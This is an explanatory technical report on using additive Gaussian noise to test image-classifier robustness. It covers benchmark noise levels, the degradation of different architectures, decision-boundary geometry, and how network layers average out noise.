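# Additive Gaussian noise as a robustness test for image classifiers, and how different architectures degrade

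## What the noise test is and how to read it

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers usually report its accuracy on clean photographs similar to those it was trained on. Robustness tests measure how much of that accuracy remains when the pictures are degraded, and adding Gaussian noise is one of the oldest and simplest of these tests. The tester adds a small random number to every pixel, runs the classifier on the result without retraining it, and then repeats this with larger random numbers. Light noise looks like film grain, while heavy noise looks like an analogue television with a poor signal.

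Write the image x as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The noisy image is then

x′ = x + η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here η is a list of n random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The identity matrix I means that the n numbers are independent, so the noise in one colour channel of a pixel is unrelated to the noise in its other two channels or in neighbouring pixels. Averaging independent errors partly cancels them, so the mean of an 8 by 8 block of one channel has noise with a standard deviation of only σ/8.

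Any image is a sum of waves, with broad shading at low spatial frequencies and fine detail at high ones. Because the noise is independent across pixels, it has the same expected power at every frequency, which is why it is called "white" noise. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so it takes much less noise to obscure fine detail than broad shapes. Blur and fog have quite different spectra.

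Noise can push pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so testers clip them. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) describes a typical full sequence: scale the image to 0–1, add the noise, clip, round to 8 bits, then normalise as in training. Clipping hardly matters at low σ, but at high σ it noticeably reduces contrast. A black pixel can only get brighter, by about 0.4σ on average, and a white pixel darkens by the same amount. With σ = 0.38, black areas average 0.15 and white areas 0.85, so the test also removes about 30% of the contrast between them.

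### Why Gaussian noise, and how far it resembles a camera

The usual justification for the test is that Gaussian noise models the noise in camera images. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) presents Gaussian noise on each colour component as a model of low-quality sensors, and *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) attributes the noise to poor light and high sensor temperature. The central limit theorem gives a reason to choose a Gaussian, since the sum of many small independent disturbances is roughly normal whatever the distribution of each one. Gaussian noise is also convenient because it has a single parameter, σ, and no preferred direction in the space of images, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

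White Gaussian noise only partly resembles camera noise, so it is mainly a standard probe and much less a simulation of bad photographs. Light arrives as discrete photons, and the resulting shot noise grows with brightness. In Cohen and Gilmore's version, a black pixel stays black, whereas Gaussian noise disturbs dark and bright pixels alike. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) lists dead, stuck and hot pixels, which are faults at fixed places on the sensor. Ordinary cameras also interpolate colours, denoise and compress, and each of those steps spreads an error over neighbouring pixels.

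### Scales for σ, and the length of the noise

Papers report σ on three scales that are easy to confuse. On the 8-bit scale, pixel values run from 0 to 255, so dividing σ by 255 converts it to the 0–1 scale. The third scale comes from normalisation, which most networks' input images go through. It subtracts each channel's training-set mean and divides by that channel's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change σ, so σ on the normalised scale is its 0–1 value divided by the channel's standard deviation.

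The strongest noise in *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* (2019) is σ = 25 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the 0–1 scale that is 25/255 = 0.098. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) lists the CIFAR-10 standard deviations for red, green and blue as 0.2470, 0.2435 and 0.2616. Dividing by these gives the noise in the network's normalised input, about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.37. The normalised figures measure the noise relative to the natural spread of pixel values, so noise with σ ≈ 0.25 on the 0–1 scale varies about as much as the pictures do.

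Some papers report the variance σ² instead of σ. One example from Cavey and colleagues has a variance of 0.05, so σ = 0.22. Verbal labels are even harder to compare between papers. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) calls 0.1 mild, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 strong, while *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* tests nothing above 4 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.016 on the 0–1 scale. From here on, σ is on the 0–1 scale.

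Another measure of the amount of noise is its length, the straight-line distance between the clean and noisy images. The squared length is the sum of n squared random numbers. Each square averages σ², so the sum averages nσ² and the typical length is σ√n. When n is in the thousands, the length barely varies from draw to draw, because its standard deviation is about σ/√2 regardless of n.

- A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and √3,072 ≈ 55.4. At σ = 0.1 the length is 5.54, the figure that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give.
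- A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, has 150,528 numbers, and √150,528 ≈ 388. At σ = 0.1 the length is 38.8.

The noise vector for the larger image is seven times longer, but that does not make it seven times as harmful, because the noise on each pixel is just as strong as in the smaller image and there are more pixels to average over.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, used the length of the noise as their measure. They scaled up a random noise pattern until a standard network (ResNet-50) gave a wrong label, then recorded the pattern's length. The median for Gaussian noise was 39.0, which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.10 at 224 by 224 pixels. The median for uniform noise was 39.1, so the choice between these two distributions seems to matter little. Other distributions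 can be more harmful. When Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to find the most harmful noise distribution, still independent from pixel to pixel, the median length fell to 16.2.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most published comparisons use two ready-made sets of corrupted images, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) at five severities each to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a 1,000-class collection. They asked researchers not to train on these images. CIFAR-10-C was made the same way from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, which makes the noisy ones harder to classify than images with freshly added noise.

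The benchmark's code defines the actual noise level for each severity from 1 to 5. The values below come from YAMLE, a machine-learning library that includes an adapted copy of that code. The noise lengths are σ√n, before clipping.

| Severity | ImageNet-C: σ | On 0–255 | Length at 224 × 224 | CIFAR-10-C: σ | On 0–255 | Length at 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 31 | 0.04 | 10 | 2.2 |
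| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 47 | 0.06 | 15 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 70 | 0.08 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 101 | 0.09 | 23 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 147 | 0.10 | 26 | 5.5 |

Rusak and colleagues state the same five values for ImageNet-C. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) confirms them by showing that images with newly generated noise at these levels matched the benchmark's images on four quality scores. For CIFAR-10-C, Cohen and Gilmore give the same range, 0.04 to 0.10.

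Severity 5 means nearly four times as much noise on ImageNet-C as on CIFAR-10-C. The worst noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between the two mildest levels of ImageNet-C, and its three highest levels are nearly identical. A score averaged over severities reflects performance at σ ≈ 0.07 on CIFAR-10-C and σ ≈ 0.2 on ImageNet-C. Image size is another reason not to carry results from one benchmark to the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) report in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their paper, that robustness on 32 by 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

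Papers disagree about whether people can still recognise objects at the top of the ImageNet-C range. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Dodge and Karam thought people could still easily recognise ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.35. The noise at severity 5 is also shorter than the formula predicts. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports a mean length of 99.3, against the 147 in the table. If those images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, clipping explains most of the gap, since it would cut the length to between 103 (if every value were black or white) and 123 (if every value were mid-grey). JPEG compression may account for the rest.

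### Four kinds of network

All the classifiers in this report consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The architectures differ mainly in which inputs each unit receives.

In a fully connected network (or "multilayer perceptron", MLP), every unit receives every output of the layer below. The image enters as a flat list of numbers, and nothing in the design indicates which pixels are neighbours. For a CIFAR-10 image, a first layer of 1,000 units alone needs about three million weights.

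In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small window, often 3 by 3 pixels, and units across the whole image share the same weights. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image therefore needs only 27 weights. Pooling layers then shrink the maps by keeping the largest response in each small window (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling). AlexNet, the usual baseline, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

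Residual networks, such as ResNet-50, are convolutional networks with skip connections. Each block computes a function F of its input x and outputs x + F(x), so the skip connection passes on x unchanged, including any noise in it. These networks rely heavily on batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread. After training, each normalisation layer uses averages stored from the training images, and noise can push the features away from those averages.

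A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and one shared linear map turns the 768 numbers of each patch into a vector. Attention layers then update each patch's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors from all patches, where the weights depend on the vectors' contents. The network has skip connections throughout. Normalisation works on each vector separately, so it needs no stored averages. The linear map is the transformer's stem, the first stage that turns pixels into features, like the first convolution in a convolutional network.

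### Reading an accuracy curve

An accuracy curve plots accuracy against σ. It starts at the clean accuracy, usually stays there at low σ, then drops and levels off near chance, which is 10% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. How much noise it takes to lower accuracy depends on the task as well as the network. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) covers σ from 0.004 (one grey level) to 1 on only two of the CIFAR-10 classes, and accuracy did not change until σ reached 0.125, which is higher than any σ used in CIFAR-10-C. A network that has to separate only two classes can lose a lot of information before it makes mistakes.

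A reader can compare two curves vertically, by each model's accuracy at a given σ such as 0.2, or horizontally, by the σ at which each model's accuracy falls to 50%. Curves sometimes cross, so which model is more accurate can depend on σ. Small gaps may also reflect chance, especially differences between training runs. Cohen and Gilmore compared networks with and without an added mechanism. When they redrew the noise three times, the measured benefit varied with a standard deviation of at most 0.26 points. Retraining changed it far more, and for their residual network the benefit ranged from 3.1 to 8.9 points over five pairs of training runs.

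Even with exact numbers, "degrades less" has several meanings. Here are two invented models from a field of ten, tested at one noise level:

| | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% | A |
| Accuracy in noise | 56% | 40% | A |
| Accuracy lost (clean minus noisy) | 24 points | 20 points | B |
| Retained accuracy (noisy divided by clean) | 70% | 67% | A |
| Clean rank, then rank in noise | 2nd, 4th | 9th, 7th | |
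| Rank difference (noise rank minus clean rank) | +2 | −2 | B |

A is the better of the two to deploy in poor light, but someone studying what makes a design resistant to noise could argue for either.

The benchmark's own scores contain the same split. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by AlexNet's total:

Corruption Error = Σ E(s) / Σ E_AlexNet(s).

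A score of 80% means four errors for every five of AlexNet's. Their Relative Corruption Error first subtracts each model's clean error:

Relative Corruption Error = Σ [E(s) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

AlexNet's totals are constant for any one corruption, so the first score ranks models by their accuracy under noise, and the second ranks them by how much accuracy they lose. A model can therefore improve on one score while getting worse on the other.

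Each measure has its own bias. Accuracy lost favors models with low clean accuracy, because they have less to lose. Retained accuracy partly corrects for this, but a model that is only guessing still scores above zero. On ten classes, such a model retains about 11% if its clean accuracy was 95%, and 20% if it was 50%. Rank difference ignores the size of the gaps between models and depends on which models are compared, and the model with the best clean accuracy can only keep its rank or drop.

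## How errors in noise relate to the decision boundary

How soon accuracy falls as noise increases depends largely on how far the test images lie from the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in image space where its label changes. For a linear classifier, an exact formula describes this relationship. Many deep networks behave enough like linear classifiers near a typical photograph for the same formula to be useful.

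### The error rate of a linear classifier

Take a problem with two classes. A linear classifier multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and picks the class from the sign of the total:

f(x) = w·x + b.

The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. The margin of an image x is its distance from that surface, d = |f(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

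Suppose the classifier labels x correctly and f(x) is positive. Adding noise η changes the total to f(x) + w·η. The term w·η is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is normal too, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The label changes when w·η falls below −f(x), which means that a standard normal number falls below −f(x)/(σ‖w‖) = −d/σ. The error rate μ is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

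where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Solving for the margin gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The error rate depends only on the ratio of the margin to the noise level σ, and not directly on the number of pixels. It is 0.13% when the margin is 3σ, 2.3% at 2σ, and 16% at σ. As σ grows, the error rate approaches 50% but stays below it, because half of all noise pushes the image away from the boundary.

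With more than two classes, noise can carry an image across any of several boundaries, and adding up the probabilities of crossing each one would double-count noise that crosses two. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, avoid this by using a multivariate normal distribution whose correlations come from the angles between the boundaries. They also show that independent noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, because the central limit theorem makes w·η roughly normal as long as a few pixels don't dominate the sum. This fits the nearly identical results of Rusak and colleagues for Gaussian and uniform noise.

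Real networks don't always follow this rule. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested OverFeat, a convolutional network for ImageNet, with independent noise that had more extreme values than Gaussian noise but essentially the same variance. This noise changed more of the network's predicted labels than Gaussian noise did.

### Why random noise is weaker than a chosen perturbation

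Ford and colleagues give an example with the dimensions of CIFAR-10. Suppose a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the boundary is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image, about 24 times as far, but 99% of the copies are still labeled correctly.

Only the part of the noise that points along w can change the label. White noise spreads its length evenly over all 3,072 directions, so its component along w has a standard deviation of 0.1. Almost all of its length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. An adversarial perturbation, a small change chosen to cause an error, can point entirely along w. Random noise with a typical length of 0.23 would have σ = 0.23/55.4 = 0.0042, so reaching the boundary would take a draw of about 55 standard deviations.

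Random noise is weaker than the best-chosen perturbation by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of input values. This factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Fawzi (2015) proved this for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial and random perturbations in trained networks. They trained convolutional networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, then searched for the smallest adversarial perturbation of each test image and found one for about 90% of them. They gave each of those images 2,000 random perturbations, with lengths up to a fixed multiple of the adversarial one. The random perturbations caused at least one error on 0.17% of the images when the maximum length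 was twice the adversarial length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. For a ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet pictures, the share was 2.5% at ten times.

These results go in the expected direction, but 41% is far too high for a flat boundary. At ten times the margin, the random component along w has a standard deviation of 10d/55.4, so the boundary is 5.5 standard deviations away. Even with 2,000 tries, only about 3 images in 100,000 should show an error. Either the attack missed smaller perturbations and the true margins were shorter, or the boundaries bend towards the images. Margins half as long as the attack suggested would more than explain the 41%.

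### Noise that is correlated between pixels

White noise is equally strong in every direction of image space, whereas correlated noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Its covariance matrix Σ lists how the noise in each pixel varies with the noise in every other. The sum w·η then has variance wᵀΣw, and the error rate of a linear classifier becomes

μ = Φ(−d‖w‖/√(wᵀΣw)).

Setting Σ = σ²I brings back the formula for white noise.

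As an example, divide each colour channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and add the same random number to all 64 pixels of a block. Each pixel's noise still has standard deviation σ, so the typical length of the noise is about the same as before. Now compare two linear classifiers, both with a margin of 0.3, at σ = 0.1:

| | Error in white noise | Error in block noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights constant within each block (broad shading) | 0.13% | 35% |
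| Weights summing to zero within each block (fine detail) | 0.13% | 0% |

The 64 errors in a block add up for the classifier that relies on broad shading, instead of partly cancelling as they do in white noise, so the noise along w is eight times as strong, but they cancel completely for the classifier that relies on fine detail. A test with white noise wouldn't distinguish these two classifiers, and noise concentrated in fine detail would do less harm to the one that relies on broad shading. A ranking of models by accuracy in white noise therefore may not hold for other kinds of noise, even if the noise on each pixel is just as strong.

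Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved a version of this result in terms of noise length. To reach a fixed error rate, the noise must be longer than the margin by a factor proportional to ‖w‖/√(wᵀΣw), with Σ scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. For white noise this factor is √n. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary near the image lies between two close parallel planes. In that case, the gradient of f at the nearest boundary point replaces w.

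Franceschi and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-19, a convolutional network, with 30,000 ImageNet photographs. They added noise only to nearly white pixels, with more noise on brighter ones, somewhat like shot noise. If the direction of the boundary has no special relation to those pixels, the factor should still be about √n. Their bounds for a 15% error rate were ½√n and 2√n, and most results fell roughly within that range. For images with many white pixels, the factor sometimes exceeded the upper bound, so the network tolerated more noise than predicted. They suggest that white pixels are often background and so are not randomly related to the boundary. If the network gives the background little weight, noise there would do less harm.

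### Curved boundaries

A deep network's decision boundary can curve, and in high dimensions even slight curvature matters. If an image with n input dimensions lies at distance d from a flat boundary, Gaussian noise strong enough to reach that boundary has a length of about d√n, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. Over a distance s in a parallel direction, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends towards or away from the image by about s²/(2R). For s = d√n, this shift is nd²/(2R), which is small compared with d only if R is much larger than nd/2.

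Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a theorem relating robustness to noise to the curvature of the decision boundary. For each point on the boundary, they considered the largest ball that fits on either side and touches the boundary there, and they used the smallest of these balls to measure curvature. They also covered cases between random and adversarial noise, in which an attacker chooses the worst perturbation that can be made by combining m random patterns (a random m-dimensional subspace). If the boundary is flat, the attacker needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times as long as the margin, where n is the number of input dimensions. When m is 1% of n, this is only ten times the margin, so noise that is almost entirely random can still be dangerous if an attacker chooses the rest.

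Under the theorem, the same factor holds, up to constants, for curved boundaries whose radius of curvature is at least about 5n/m margins. For a single random direction (m = 1) and a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is more than 750,000 margins. This condition is very strict, and it must hold even in the most sharply curved direction at the worst point of the boundary between two classes.

Measurements on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset agreed closely with the theory. The combinations were LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10, and two VGG networks on ImageNet. The required length averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction for m between n/4 and n/100. But n/100 is about 1,500 dimensions for an ImageNet picture, so these averages are weaker evidence about purely random noise. Fawzi and colleagues also plotted slices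 of the boundary along random directions, and these were nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met.

Later work helps explain why random noise may meet so little curvature. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that decision boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. White noise is spread across all directions, so little of its length lies along those few. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds that boundaries lie close to natural images within large subspaces, across architectures and datasets, and that networks with more curved boundaries tend to be more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

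### From margins to an accuracy curve

The formula so far gives the error rate for noisy copies of a single image. A test set contains N images with different margins, and for a linear classifier its accuracy is the average

accuracy(σ) = (1/N) Σ Φ(dᵢ/σ),

where dᵢ is the margin of image i, counted as negative if the classifier already gets the clean image wrong. The distribution of margins determines the whole curve. In the table below, one classifier has a margin of 0.3 on every image, while another has a margin of 0.1 on half of the images and 0.5 on the other half. Both have a mean margin of 0.3 and a clean accuracy of 100%.

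| σ | Images with margin 0.1 | Images with margin 0.5 | Half of each | All margins 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.7% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 100% | 92.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 69.1% | 99.4% | 84.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 89.4% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| 0.8 | 55.0% | 73.4% | 64.2% | 64.6% |

With equal margins, accuracy has a long plateau and then drops steeply, but with mixed margins it falls sooner and more gradually because images near the boundary are misclassified first. Clean accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, since it depends only on which side of the boundary each image is on. Differences in margins could also make two curves cross. If the larger margin were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the mixed classifier would still be less accurate at σ = 0.1 (92.1% against 99.9%) but more accurate at σ = 0.8 (72.2% against 64.6%).

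Margins vary a lot between images in real test sets. Han and colleagues estimated the chance that noise leaves the label unchanged for each CIFAR-10 test image. The most stable images tended to have bright colours and an object that stood out from its background, while in the least stable ones the object and background had similar, neutral colours. Their ResNet-18 was much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes. Errors are also spread across many images, not just a few difficult ones. Ford and colleagues found that about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand at σ = 0.1, even for a model trained on that noise.

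Flat boundaries and zero-mean noise can't explain every case. Tabacof and Valle made 100 noisy copies of each starting image, using both ordinary images and adversarial versions of them. With OverFeat, the copies of nearly every starting image either all kept its label or all lost it, whereas MNIST had more intermediate cases. Zero-mean Gaussian noise moves at most about half the copies across a single flat boundary. For all of them to lose the label, either the region with that label must end in almost every direction from the image, or the noise must push every copy the same way. The noise in this experiment could have a non-zero mean, so the second explanation is also possible.

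### Small noise and the Jacobian

Finding the margin of a deep network requires a search for the nearest error. A cheaper measure of sensitivity needs only the derivatives at the clean image. Let f(x) now be the list of the network's outputs, one for each class, and let J be its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. For small noise, f(x + η) − f(x) ≈ Jη, and therefore

E‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² ≈ E‖Jη‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Jᵢⱼ Jᵢₖ E[ηⱼηₖ].

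The noise values are independent with mean zero, so E[ηⱼηₖ] is zero unless j = k, when it equals σ². Only the squared derivatives remain:

E‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = σ²‖J‖².

Here ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) used this norm to compare thousands of fully connected networks and found that those with smaller norms tended to classify new images better.

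The approximation becomes inaccurate once the noise is large enough to change J. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Such a network is exactly linear within each region of image space where the same units are active, and J changes abruptly when noise switches a unit on or off. In experiments on MNIST, Novak and colleagues found that J was smaller and these switches rarer near training images than elsewhere. Strong noise moves an image away from the training set, so the Jacobian at the clean image probably understates the network's sensitivity at the noisy one.

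The formula σ²‖J‖² also grows without limit as σ increases, but the squared change can never exceed 2 if the outputs are class probabilities.

Even where the linear approximation is accurate, it gives only the size of the change in the outputs. Whether the label changes also depends on how far the winning class leads its rivals. Han and colleagues therefore estimate the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the winning class and each rival by the length of that gap's gradient. They then put these distances into the multi-class version of the linear formula. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the estimate became less accurate as σ grew. Averaging the gap and its gradient over several noisy copies of the input improved it, because the linear approximation then fits the whole noisy neighbourhood and not just its centre.

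### Tests of the half-space picture

If the boundary near an image is flat, the errors fill the half-space beyond it. To test this, Ford and colleagues took each test image and measured the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies cause an error, and the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-based search could find. For a linear classifier, the distance should be 2.33 times the noise level. They tested ordinary and noise-trained models on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial perturbations.

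Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained model deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted from its noise results. Because the search can miss nearer errors, the measured distances are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error, so a small excess over the prediction is weak evidence against a flat boundary.

For individual images, the predicted and measured distances to the boundary can agree only roughly. The classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of 0.25 to that boundary, and a search for the same wrong label found an error at 0.19. But a search that accepted any wrong label found an error at just 0.024, where the label was "indri", a kind of lemur. If that boundary were flat too, 38% of the noisy copies would be labeled "indri". For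 a CIFAR-10 image with 0.21% errors at σ = 0.04, the search found an error at 0.159. The paper gives the predicted distance as 0.081, but its formula yields 0.115.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a fraction μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distance equals this bound when the error set is a half-space. For any architecture, if 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are errors, then at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

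This limit applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image. For example, if a CIFAR-10 classifier fails only when the noise is longer than 5.71, which happens about 1% of the time at σ = 0.1, the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error. But the noise typically has length 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, within the limit of 0.23. Ford and colleagues tested real networks by taking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searching for the nearest error to each copy. All five models came close to the limit, so a model whose noisy copies were much farther from errors would have to make far fewer errors in noise.

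Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its labels for noisy copies of an image, and uses the same formula to give a guarantee for the clean image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that if the winning class has probability p > ½ under the noise, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the vote, and that a linear classifier is the worst case. The guarantee takes a lot of computation, with *RRISE* (2026) citing up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image.

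One model tested by Ford and colleagues was a clear exception to the link between robustness to small perturbations and robustness to noise. Adversarial training on MNIST had made it more robust to small perturbations, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it was only 78.2% accurate, against 96.9% for an ordinary model. On clean images the two were almost equally accurate, at 98.4% and 99.2%. The adversarially trained model seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Small changes to a black or white pixel then have no effect, but a change that crosses the threshold turns black into white or white into black. With a threshold at 0.5, for example, an adversary limited to small changes in each pixel could flip none of the black and white pixels, while noise with σ = 0.3 would flip about 5% of them, or some 37 of the 784 in an MNIST image.

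## How layers pass on or average out noise

Following the noise through a network layer by layer helps explain why one architecture tolerates more noise than another. A margin doesn't explain this because it describes the whole network. A layer's noise gain is the noise variance leaving it divided by the noise variance entering it. A low noise gain isn't enough to make a layer robust, because the layer may weaken the image just as much.

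### Units that match the image

On a noisy image, a unit with weights w computes w·x + w·η. As in a linear classifier, the noise term has variance σ²‖w‖², so the unit's noise gain is ‖w‖². Its signal-to-noise ratio is

w·x / (σ‖w‖).

Scaling all the weights up or down doesn't change this ratio, so only their pattern matters. The product w·x can't exceed ‖w‖‖x‖ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and it reaches that limit when w is a positive multiple of x. The ratio therefore reaches its maximum, ‖x‖/σ, when the weights have the same pattern as the image the unit has to detect. Engineers call such a unit a matched filter. The best weights for telling two images apart have the same pattern as the difference between them.

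Matching a unit's weights to a pattern helps more when the unit covers more pixels. Suppose a faint pattern raises or lowers every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05. In noise with σ = 0.1, a single value has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5. The ratio is 2.6 for a matched unit that covers a 3 by 3 window (27 values) and 28 for one that covers the whole image (3,072 values). A fully connected layer can therefore average out noise very well in one step, while a convolutional network needs several layers to combine evidence from the whole image.

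A layer has to handle many images, so it can't match all of them. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, derive the effect of a whole layer with weight matrix M. Up to a scaling of the noise, their result is that the layer multiplies the ratio of noise power to signal power by

‖M‖²‖x‖² / (n‖Mx‖²),

where n is the number of inputs and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This factor is about 1 for random weights and 1/n if every unit matches x. If a layer preserves r directions of image space equally and ignores the rest, the factor is r/n for images that lie within those directions. The more kinds of difference between images a layer preserves, the less noise it can remove.

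### Weights that clean images leave untrained

Training on clean images doesn't favour weights with low noise gain, because the loss depends on the weights w only through their outputs w·x on those images, and many weight patterns with very different noise gains produce nearly the same outputs.

The clearest case is a pixel that is black in every training image. The gradient for a first-layer weight is a sum over training images, and each term contains the value of that weight's pixel. If the value is always 0, the gradient is 0 and the weight keeps its random starting value. The weight has no effect on clean images, but in a noisy image it passes on noise like any other. (If normalisation moves black away from 0, all such weights of a unit shift by the same amount, which acts like an extra constant, and their random differences remain.)

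In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are black in all 60,000 training images. In a very wide layer, weights may hardly move from their starting values, and these pixels would then contribute 67/784 = 8.5% of the noise variance. Deleting them would reduce the noise as much as lowering σ by about 4%.

In small networks the effect is probably negligible. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) reports the weight statistics of MNIST networks with 20 units per hidden layer. In one network, the first-layer units had an average noise gain of 52.8. If the weights started with the default variance of the software library Keras, which is 2/(784 + 20) = 0.0025, the 67 pixels contribute only 0.17 of that gain, or 0.3%. The average gain would have started at about 2, so training on clean digits made it roughly 27 times larger.

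Pixels that vary a little probably matter more than pixels that never vary. The first 154 or so principal components of MNIST images hold 95% of the variance. The other 630 hold 5% of the variance but 80% of any white noise. Because the images vary so little along these 630 directions, the gradients along them are also small. A network can leave its weights along many of these directions close to their random starting values and still classify clean digits well.

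Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can remove these leftovers. With the settings that Arora and colleagues used to train VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, a weight with no gradient would shrink to about 0.3% of its starting value.

### Filters and downsampling

The noise gain of a convolution with filter K is ‖K‖², the sum of the filter's squared weights. A filter that averages a k by k block has k² weights of 1/k² each, which gives

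‖K‖² = k² × (1/k²)² = 1/k².

The noise gain is 0.0625 for a 4 by 4 block and 0.0039 for a 16 by 16 block.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar law for a broader class of low-pass filters, which keep broad shading and suppress fine detail. Its first theorem assumes that the response of a filter of width k to a wave of frequency r is at most (1 + βkr)^(−1−δ) for some positive constants β and δ. White noise has the same power at every frequency, so the noise gain equals the average squared response over all frequencies. The response is large only for frequencies below roughly 1/k, which fill an area proportional to 1/k² in the two-dimensional frequency plane. The noise gain is therefore at most C/k² for some constant C, and doubling the filter's width cuts this bound to a quarter.

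Their second theorem covers shrinking an image by a factor of s. A low-pass filter whose width is proportional to s first smooths the image, and then only every s-th pixel in each direction remains. The noise gain for each remaining pixel is at most C′/s², where C′ is another constant. The smoothing accounts for all of this reduction, since dropping pixels doesn't change the noise in the others. For a reduction from 384 to 224 pixels a side, s is 1.71, and Kim and colleagues estimate that the noise variance falls to about 34% of its original value.

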